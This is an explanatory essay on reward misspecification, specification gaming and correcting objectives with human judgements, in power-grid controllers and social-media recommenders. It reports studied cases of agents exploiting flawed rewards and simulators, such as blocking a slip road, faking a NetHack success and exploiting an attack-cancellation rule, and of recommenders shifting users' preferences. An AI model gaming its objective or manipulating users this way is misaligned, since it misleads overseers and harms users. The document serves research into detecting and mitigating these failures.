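Researchers had collected examples of reward hacking for years. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied systematically how it changes as agents become more capable. They used four simulators: road traffic in which a program drives some of the cars, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards with deliberate faults. Some gave a consideration the wrong weight, some replaced it with a different measurement, and one measured only part of the road. They trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on a "true" reward.

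The main test varied the size of the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those five it fell suddenly.

The clearest case involves a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the car into the traffic, which slowed the other vehicles a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road instead. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the stopped car made no progress. Extrapolating from the results for smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

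Pan and colleagues also found that in most cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation across 30 runs of the same policy, even where hacking occurred. Engineers therefore can't validate a reward function by showing that it tracks the real goal in past data, because a new policy may behave in ways those data don't contain. The choice of stress test matters too. A Riverraid proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly caused no problems as networks grew, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

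The five cases are not equally convincing, because the researchers also chose the true reward used to judge the policies. In the COVID simulation, the larger policy brought in restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It lost points because the true reward included the political harm of acting before the public could see a reason. In the diabetes simulation, the larger policy reduced medical risk but spent more on insulin than it saved on emergency visits, which is a failure for a patient short of money but perhaps not for others. The traffic results don't depend on such a judgement. The paper also set a task for programs that try to detect such policies.

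### Faults in the objective and faults in the simulator

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their makers, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. The accounts were selected for being surprising, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. The paper is more useful for its distinction between agents that exploit a flawed objective and agents that exploit a flawed environment.

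A well-known flawed objective comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race but averaged 20 per cent more points than human players. In StarCraft II experiments, agents were rewarded for damaging enemies whose shields regenerate, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again. The designer of a power grid agent could make the same mistake by rewarding it for every overload it relieves, because an agent that can switch lines could create overloads in order to relieve them.

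When the researchers removed that step-by-step reward and the StarCraft agents had only to win, the agents exploited the environment. They moved outside the area where the learning program had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them. The objective was reasonable, but the software around it was flawed. Physical equipment can be exploited too. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to configure a circuit to generate a steady signal. It instead produced a radio receiver that picked up emissions from nearby computers.

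Some gaps in an objective stay hidden until a better agent exploits them. One task in the dungeon game NetHack is to reach a character called the Oracle. An agent appeared to succeed 40 per cent of the time, far more often than earlier agents. It was actually staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which the simulator recorded as a success. Earlier algorithms had used the same simulator without finding this exploit. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers should keep distrusting an objective even after extensive testing, which agrees with Pan's results.

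Designers who already know about an exploit can penalize it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this on a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. The reward was based on a sensor that counted squares that didn't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earned as much as removing it. An agent trained on this reward alone delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then added a fixed penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The agent trained with this penalty covered no dirt and delivered two of the four loads.

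The experiment also has an exact accounting rule, which makes it more informative than its size suggests:

$$\text{proxy total} = \text{true total} + \text{cost total}$$

Every piece of dirt that the sensor stops detecting is in the bin, under a rug or still in the agent's hands, so the cost measures the whole gap between the sensor-based reward and what people want. If a program capped the cost at $K$ in every episode, for instance by ending the episode, the true total could not fall more than $K$ below the proxy total. A penalty does not guarantee this, because it discourages the behaviour only on average. Osei proved the result for the cap but trained only with the penalty.

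In the final tally, the penalised agent still had a cost of 1 without covering anything, so it must have ended the episode holding dirt it never delivered, possibly because it ran out of time. Its improvement may also be partly due to recordings of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. The accounting works only because Osei knew every way to fool the sensor in advance, and no such complete list exists for a power grid.

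### The lines that stayed out of service

The AI4RealNet benchmark has a gap of this sort. Its grid has 186 lines in three regions, and a scripted opponent can attack 22 of the lines, each attack putting one out of service for about two hours. The opponent follows a hidden schedule for each region, with attacks nominally 32 hours apart. When an attack is due, it picks one of that region's attackable lines, favouring the heavily loaded ones. But if any attackable line in the region is already out, the simulator cancels the attack. Any further attacks that come due while the line stays out are used up with no effect.

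Krame Kadurha's team built a controller that takes advantage of this rule by keeping one attackable line out of service in each region. The team chose the three lines beforehand, picking ones whose absence would least strain the rest of the grid and would not split it. Whenever the busiest line on the grid is at or below 95 per cent of its limit, the controller disconnects any of the three that are in service. It simulates most of its other actions before taking them, but not this one, so it may disconnect a line when that is unsafe.

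The team then ran the controller on 764 week-long scenarios, with and without the opening of these lines:

| | Attacks that took place | Weeks completed, of 764 |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 62 | 706 |
| Without opening the chosen lines | 2,378 | 679 |

The controller completed 60 weeks only with the policy and 33 only without it, a net gain of 27 weeks that is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.007$). Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that the attack counts measure how often the controller faced an attack and don't show that it withstands attacks any better. On a real grid, a storm can still hit when one line is already down. Keeping three lines out would leave fewer routes for the power when the next one failed, and an attacker free to choose another target could exploit that.

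People designed this policy, and the controller has no learned decision rule. The designers disclosed the trick in their abstract and discussed its limits, so no machine was deceiving its operators. The case matters because any optimiser could have exploited the same gap, including one whose makers would not have noticed. The team also tested a simple program that only reconnected lines. It was attacked 3,513 times and completed 92 weeks, while a program that did nothing was attacked 1,226 times and completed 152. An agent learning by trial and error could earn more reward just by failing to reconnect a line after an attack, without discovering the cancellation rule. An engineer reading its record might mistake this for caution.

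None of the three ways of writing the 15-minute rule would catch this. Fewer attacks generally mean fewer overloads, so the policy would probably look better under the penalty, the average cost and the formula. RL2Grid's overload constraint would not count the three lines either, because the controller disconnected them itself. A separate requirement, the N-1 standard, is missing, and Marchesini and colleagues list it among the things their benchmark still lacks. They suggest testing the loss of each component individually instead of leaving failures to a random opponent. A controller could not avoid that test by keeping a line out, because there would be no schedule of attacks to cancel.

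## Can people correct an objective by judging behaviour?

Engineers cannot list every fault in a reward function in advance, but they often recognise bad behaviour when they see it. A grid engineer who watched a controller keep three healthy lines out of service all week would probably object, even if no rule forbade it. Several methods try to use such judgements to improve the objective. In some, a person compares recordings or demonstrates the job, and in others the person writes a draft reward or overrides an action. Each method's mathematics includes an assumption about how that person behaves.

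### From a choice to a number

The formula that Christiano's team used to predict choices between clips is called the Bradley-Terry model. For two trajectories with total rewards $r(\tau_1)$ and $r(\tau_2)$, it can be written as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2))}}$$

Suppose an engineer compares two simulated weeks with the same weather and faults. Week A had 300 megawatt-hours of redispatch and two late steps under the 15-minute rule. Week B had 500 megawatt-hours and no late steps. The proxy reward subtracts 1 point per 100 megawatt-hours and half a point per late step, so A scores −4 and B scores −5. Under the model, this one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance that the engineer prefers A.

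The engineer picks B. Training measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the engineer's choice, here $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. Raising the penalty for a late step from 0.5 to 1.5 points would put A at −6 and B at −5, which would cut the error to 0.31. Making redispatch free would put A at −1 and B at 0, which fits the engineer's choice equally well but would teach the controller to redispatch without restraint.

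### Repairing a proxy reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, deal with this ambiguity in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the reward function that a person wrote and adds a learned correction $g$ to each step:

$$\hat r(s, a, s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The correction starts at zero. The algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, then records it and a reference policy, such as an older controller or hand-written rules. A judge compares pairs of recordings, one from each policy. The algorithm fits a neural network for $g$ to all the judge's choices so far, trains a new policy on the corrected reward, and repeats the process.

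The network minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a trajectory. The first term is the Bradley-Terry error, which pushes the corrected reward to agree with the judge. The second covers pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly, and discourages any change to either trajectory. The third covers pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It discourages changes to the preferred trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other one. In the grid example, free redispatch would add 5 points to the preferred week B, at a cost of $25\lambda_2$. The higher penalty for late steps leaves B alone and costs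 nothing. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, in case the proxy was too harsh somewhere rather than too generous.

The researchers tested the method on three of the tasks from Pan's study and on a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes.

| Task | Result of training on the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
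| Traffic | Cars block the slip road | Imitates a model of human driving | 361 |
| Pandemic | Strict lockdown even when infections are low | Imitates real governments' measures | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Lower costs, worse health | Imitates a few runs of a conventional controller | 1,521 |
| Tomatoes | Agent stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

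The team tested reward repair against five other methods. One kept the faulty proxy and penalised the policy for straying from the reference. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with this penalty and one without. The last two learned a correction using only the Bradley-Terry error, again one with the penalty and one without. The main results are averages over three independent runs with different random seeds. After two rounds, reward repair was ahead of all five methods on the pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, but on traffic it only matched learning from scratch. When the team repeated the experiment with nine seeds, reward repair significantly beat every other method in at least one round on every task except traffic, and no other method significantly beat it once the comparisons had begun.

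The tomato task shows why some competing methods did badly. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that started from scratch had learned that entering a tomato square was good, so its agent stayed on one square. One of the correction methods compared only recordings of its own policy. The agent headed for the sprinkler in all of them, so the method learned to value the tomatoes on the way there and never explored the rest.

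A program, not a person, chose between these recordings. It chose at random, with probabilities calculated from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry model, so its mistakes followed the same pattern that the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that expert judges would have cost too much. The study shows that the algorithm can use good judgements, but not that people can supply them for a 192-step pandemic or 1,920 steps of insulin dosing. On the tomato task, performance fell when the team doubled the noise, which cut the simulated judge's accuracy from 90 to 75 per cent. The team also tuned the learning settings with recordings from a policy trained on the true reward, which nobody would have in practice.

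People's judgements of behaviour can differ a lot from a formula's scores. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found that hand-written rewards for drone acrobatics agreed with human choices only 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

Expert time is another obstacle. At five minutes per pair, one round would take 30 hours for traffic and 520 for the pandemic. The pandemic pairs reuse the same 158 recordings, so rating each recording once would be much quicker. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) avoids using expert time by taking its preferences from a language model, but traffic engineers might not agree with them.

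Reward repair can also stop too early. Once the new policy beats the reference and the original proxy also scores it higher, the second term of the loss resists further changes, even if a much better policy exists. The paper gives a small example where this happens. Its mathematical guarantee is only that a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference, provided judges make no errors and judge by the quality of the decisions.

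### Demonstrations and draft rewards

A controller can also learn from people doing the job. The simplest way is to copy their actions, known as behaviour cloning. Van der Sar and colleagues found some form of imitation in eight of the 22 grid methods they surveyed, though the "expert" can be another program. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further and infers the reward function that the demonstrator seems to be maximising. A common version assumes that

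$$P(\tau \mid w) \propto e^{\,w^\top \phi(\tau)}$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ lists measured features of a trajectory, such as total redispatch and late steps, and $w$ holds their weights. The algorithm looks for weights that make the recorded behaviour likely.

This assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal and that the listed features cover everything that matters to them. Operators might never split a certain substation because they know its breaker sticks, or because they never learned the manoeuvre. If the features include neither the breaker's condition nor the operators' training, the algorithm will infer in both cases that splitting is undesirable.

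Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use the designer's draft reward as the evidence. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass, and tests the reward on maps without lava. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the draft is no evidence that lava is safe. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they had in mind:

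$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the draft, $w^*$ the true weights, $\tilde M$ the training environment and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that the draft produces there. A larger $\beta$ means more trust in the designer. Bayes' rule gives a range of plausible true rewards, and the robot plans cautiously across that range. On a map with lava, a robot that took the draft literally drove through the lava, while the cautious one went around it.

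Likewise, a grid reward written for scenarios without batteries would not be evidence that battery wear doesn't matter. But caution helps only if a familiar option exists, and on an overloaded grid every option may be unfamiliar. The draft reward must also work in training. Hatgis-Kessell's team note that this assumption fails in their own tasks, where the proxies already caused bad behaviour during training. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by accepting a separate draft for each environment, perhaps one for a winter peak and another for a windy night. It combines the drafts by assuming that the designer wrote each one independently.

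### Overrides as training data

Operators override the controller in the course of their work, so collecting this evidence takes little extra effort. Some methods treat the operator's replacement action as a demonstration, which assumes the action was good. *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains that another method, RLIF, uses only the moment when the person steps in and treats it as a negative reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over the steps just before the override, with the largest share on the last step. It penalises only the first few overrides in a run, so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward.

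These penalties are based on the assumption that people step in because of what the controller has just done. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people supervising a simulated robot arm, recording about 200,000 steps. The robot's current action was about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and their corrections were worse than ordinary human demonstrations. *Q-OIL* therefore gave the robot a temporary bonus for trying what people did, without forcing it to copy them.

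*MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene as also depending on what the person expects the robot to do, how much is at stake and how much effort intervening takes. An operator may therefore leave an action alone only because they are busy.

Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, propose learning from overrides in data-centre networks, where a program recommends whether to remove a faulty component. The program keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each type of situation. A "like" moves the score part of the way towards 1, and an override moves it part of the way towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, one override lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.64. The reported results come from simulated operators whose feedback follows a known preference, so the method was not tested with operators who are systematically wrong.

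People's corrections sometimes make results worse. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, ran a randomised experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company, where an algorithm decides how much to restock. Workers who could override it freely cut stock by 1.95 per cent, but sales fell by 1.19 per cent. Workers who could reduce only two products per machine cut stock by 1.28 per cent without hurting sales, because they chose the products better. The experiment did not train the algorithm on the overrides. Training on the free overrides would probably have taught it to understock some products, so the limited ones look like better training data.

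When people override a system, their changes can reveal gaps in its objective. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* found that store managers improved on an automatic ordering system by considering the work of handling deliveries and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the system ignored. A method that learned from their changes then spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with similar average stock. But the size of a correction can also depend on people's attitude to the machine. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers react more strongly to errors from AI systems, based on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations at a retailer.

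### Can experts judge long recordings?

Some of the best evidence comes from air traffic control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) asked instructors at the British training college to grade 19 half-hour recordings, some of trainees and some of automated agents. At least seven instructors graded each recording. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This is far better than chance, though the instructors still disagreed considerably, and their grades were as consistent for the agents as for the trainees.

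The team also put two agents through the college's assessment. One followed expert rules and the other used an optimiser, so neither was a learned controller. Both kept aircraft the required distance apart throughout but failed on safety, because some of their instructions left aircraft safe only if events went as predicted. A reward that measured distance alone would not have penalised this. The developers revised the rule-based agent after reading the assessors' comments, and seven months later it passed in planning, coordination and aircraft handling but still failed on safety. The experts' judgements helped, but programmers had to turn the written comments into code.

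Similar work with grid operators is at an earlier stage. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on a European project, lists inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based learning among the project's methods for grids, railways and air traffic. It does not report a controller that improved because operators judged its behaviour.

### The summary shapes the judgement

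The instructors could watch each half-hour on a familiar radar display. But a week on the 186-line grid contains 2,016 steps and about 375,000 line loadings, and two weeks of stock records can be just as hard to review. Operators need a summary to compare such recordings, and the summary's designer decides what they can notice.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether presentation changes how people judge behaviour. People learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then chose the better of two routes. One group also saw each route's points so far, and another saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play. Neither group was told to use these figures, but each group's choices shifted significantly towards the measure it saw. Training people to judge by one of the two measures also changed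 their choices, as did rewording the question in some cases. All the groups learned the same scoring rules, so the differences came from the presentation rather than from what people were trying to achieve.

Control room designers have to choose which of the two figures to show operators. A week with a storm may end with more overloads than a calm week even though the controller made better decisions. Operators who see only totals are therefore likely to reward good luck. Engineers can avoid much of this problem by simulating both policies with the same weather and faults, as in the example of weeks A and B.

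Omissions from the summary are harder to deal with. Designers will tend to show the quantities they already measure. These are often the terms of the proxy reward, in which case the operator judges behaviour by the same proxy they are meant to correct. A summary of overloads, costs and completed weeks would have favoured the controller that kept three lines open to cancel attacks. A stock summary with total sales and average inventory could fail to show that one shop runs out of bread every Saturday. More comparisons would not help in either case, because every judge would be missing the same information.

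A summary should therefore include measurements from outside the reward, such as lines out of service, the result of losing each component in turn, or the worst day at each shop. Operators also need a way to open the underlying record and to write down objections that no figure captures, as the air traffic assessors did. Engineers can test the display by showing the same pair of weeks in two layouts. If an operator's preference reverses, the layout probably influenced the choice, and that comparison is a poor basis for changing the reward.

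## How can a recommender be overseen when clicks are a poor guide to what people want?

A recommender collects far more human reactions than a panel of expert judges could provide, because it records every like, reply and pause. These reactions show what held people's attention, which is not always what they would choose to see. For example, someone may stop to read an insulting post and wish a minute later that they hadn't seen it, but the recommender records only that they stopped.

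### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms build a feed in similar stages. X, formerly Twitter, has published unusual detail about its own. According to X (2026), the system first collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, then searches the rest of the platform for others. For that search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It also removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts.

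A ranking model then predicts how likely this user is to like, reply to, share, linger on, hide or report each remaining post. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u, i) = \sum_k w_k \, P(a_k \mid u, i)$$

Here $P(a_k \mid u, i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $a_k$ on post $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that action, which is positive for liking the post and negative for blocking its author. Before sorting the posts, the system lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly.

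The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights, so the weights come closest to a statement of what the feed is for. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, "not interested" has a weight of −20, and engineers are considering giving a reply a weight of 10 or 2.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 2 |
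|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Explanation of new bus routes | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Changing this one weight reverses the order, although every prediction stays the same. Which value is better depends on what the replies contain. Sixty replies per thousand views could be a good discussion or an angry argument, and the formula scores both the same.

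In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. This example comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms and presents their experience alongside leaked and published evidence.

### What X has disclosed

Twitter first published ranking code in 2023. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, concluded from an accompanying file that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like half as much as a retweet. When X released its rebuilt system in January 2026, it left out the weights, and PPC Land (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell how much a reply mattered compared with a repost. X added the working weights on 13 August. They counted copying a post's link 40 times as much as a like, according to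 *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

The weights have kept changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* compares successive releases and finds that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, when the weight on a like was 0.708. If the chance of "not interested" rises by one percentage point, it therefore cancels a rise of almost 79 points in the chance of a like. X has also written code that ignores predicted replies to posts designed to attract them. Mick could not confirm that this code was running, because the final switch is not in the public code. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post.

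YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook publish much less about their systems. Even complete code would show how a system scores posts but not what ends up in anyone's feed.

X's ranking model is adapted from Grok-1, a language model, but users cannot converse with it. It takes in a record of past likes, replies and shares and returns probabilities, so a user cannot ask it to show fewer arguments. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so engineers no longer write rules about which posts are relevant. Separately, the system uses language models to read posts and label them, for example as spam.

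### Why a feed is harder to watch than a grid

The people who set a feed's weights mostly see totals for its users, such as daily visits and time spent. A program can raise an alarm when the flow on a power line passes the line's rated limit, but nobody has set such a limit for how much hostility a feed may contain or how far it may move someone's opinions.

The totals can also mislead at first. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but had recovered and was rising after three months. Cunningham and colleagues, who describe both cases, say that platforms typically test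 a change for one or two weeks before launching it. A test that short would probably have favoured the wrong feed in both cases.

Effects on people's lives are even harder to detect. Even large changes in ranking usually move measures such as well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). A simple experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. For example, a run of diet videos may harm someone with an eating disorder even though most people can watch it safely.

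### Can a recommender change the preferences that judge it?

A person's tastes can change with what the feed shows, whereas a power line's limit doesn't depend on how the controller has treated the line. A recommender trained on clicks can therefore raise its score either by finding posts that suit the user or by changing the user's tastes to match the posts it shows. Researchers call such a change an induced preference shift.

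Suppose a user clicks on 30 per cent of posts in a varied mix. The user clicks on only 20 per cent of partisan posts at first, but develops a taste for them after seeing ten and then clicks on 50 per cent. Over ten posts, the varied mix gets 3 clicks on average and the partisan posts get 2. Over 100 posts, the varied mix gets 30 and the partisan posts get 47. A system that maximises the chance of a click on the next post would show this user the varied mix, while one that maximises total clicks over 100 posts would show the partisan posts.

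*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2023) found this behaviour in a simulation of political content. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because this made its later ones succeed more reliably.

Training a recommender to look only one step ahead does not always remove the incentive to change its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike gave simulated recommenders a short-sighted objective, but added an outer process that compared several learners over time and copied the settings of the best. Strong versions of this process favoured learners that had changed their users in ways that helped the learners. Moving the learners between groups of users corrected the problem in the simpler tests, because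 a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had caused. Platforms arguably run such an outer process by hand when they compare versions of a feed for months and keep the one that brings more people back.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), propose checking for such shifts before a recommender goes into use. They train a model on past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender, and compare the result with a change that the designers consider safe. In simplified form, the recommender then maximises

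$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] - \lambda \, D\left(\theta^{\pi}, \theta^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

where $r_t$ is engagement at step $t$, $D$ measures the distance between users' predicted preferences under the recommender, $\theta^{\pi}$, and the safe ones, $\theta^{\text{safe}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In simulations, the penalised recommender avoided manipulative shifts and still produced engagement. Designers still have to decide which changes are safe. One candidate is the way preferences would develop without the recommender, but that is hard to define for someone who has got most of their news from feeds for ten years. People also often want their tastes to change, as when they discover a new kind of music.

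These studies show that the incentive exists if people respond like the simulated users, which the researchers programmed to be easy to influence. Many deployed feeds, including X's, also add up predictions of immediate responses instead of planning a sequence of posts. This does not rule out the danger, because Google researchers have described live tests of reinforcement learning on YouTube. But the case for one well-known example, that YouTube's recommendations drew viewers down "rabbit holes" towards extreme videos, has weakened. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that later studies found viewers often reached such videos through subscriptions and outside links.

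*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a deployed system. The researchers randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. About 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on these opinions.

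The accounts people follow help explain the difference. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and those users kept following them after it was switched off. Since a feed draws on followed accounts, the algorithm changed its own later inputs. That does not mean it had learned to do so because this raised engagement. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or hostility between parties, and people who had opted out of X's default feed may respond differently from most users. Still, an engineer who tested the algorithm only by switching it off would have concluded that it had no political effect.

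### Do people want what the algorithm selects?

Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users directly what they wanted to see. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

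Users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform, so people were spending more time on a feed whose political content they liked less.

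The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Asking people what they want therefore makes a feed less angry, but may also mean they see less from the other side. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing people more from their own side. Both feeds were drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

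### What happens when researchers rerank a feed

An audit like this cannot show how a different ranking would affect people over time. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi et al., 2024) describes a way to test this without the platform's help, using a browser extension that intercepts the feed and reorders it before the user sees it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X with 1,256 people before the 2024 American election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension made no changes for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down for some people and added more of them for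 others.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are uncertain, and the plausible range for the warming is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Seeing fewer flagged posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the feed, but not in a survey afterwards. Time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly, although the study may have been too small to detect a change.

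*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X feeds over six months around the same election. Each of the 9,386 participants was assigned to one of the rankings or to a control group. Averaged over all five rankings, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, roughly reversing two and a half years of its long-term growth in the United States.

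Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, but time on X rose by 19 seconds. A less divisive feed therefore does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly in the groups that saw added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while people mostly use social media on phones, so changing every feed on a platform might have larger effects. It might also change what people post, which no experiment on individual users can measure.

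### Changing what goes into the score

The simplest remedy is to keep the weighted sum and add better terms to it. Platforms can ask a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict the answer for everyone else. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, including such predictions in the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent. One platform reported that predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's answers, so they are weak evidence about any single post and more useful when averaged over many.

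Survey results also depend on the wording of the question, since people give different answers about whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. This made the survey useful for justifying a decision but less useful as independent evidence of what users wanted.

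Another kind of term comes from a classifier trained on examples people have labelled for a value such as accuracy or civility. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turns social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a ranking objective, and Piccardi's experiment tested that approach on live feeds. Such classifiers have measurable effects, but each covers only the problem its designers chose, and platforms have seldom involved users in that choice.

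Ranking by agreement across groups, often called bridging, does not require anyone to define good content in advance. Suppose 90 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans like one post, while 45 per cent of both like another. The first post has the higher average, 50 per cent to 45. Ranking by the lower of the two groups' figures puts the second post ahead, 45 to 10. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with politically diverse support tended to be of higher quality, and Twitter researchers reported that fact-checking notes chosen this way were more helpful.

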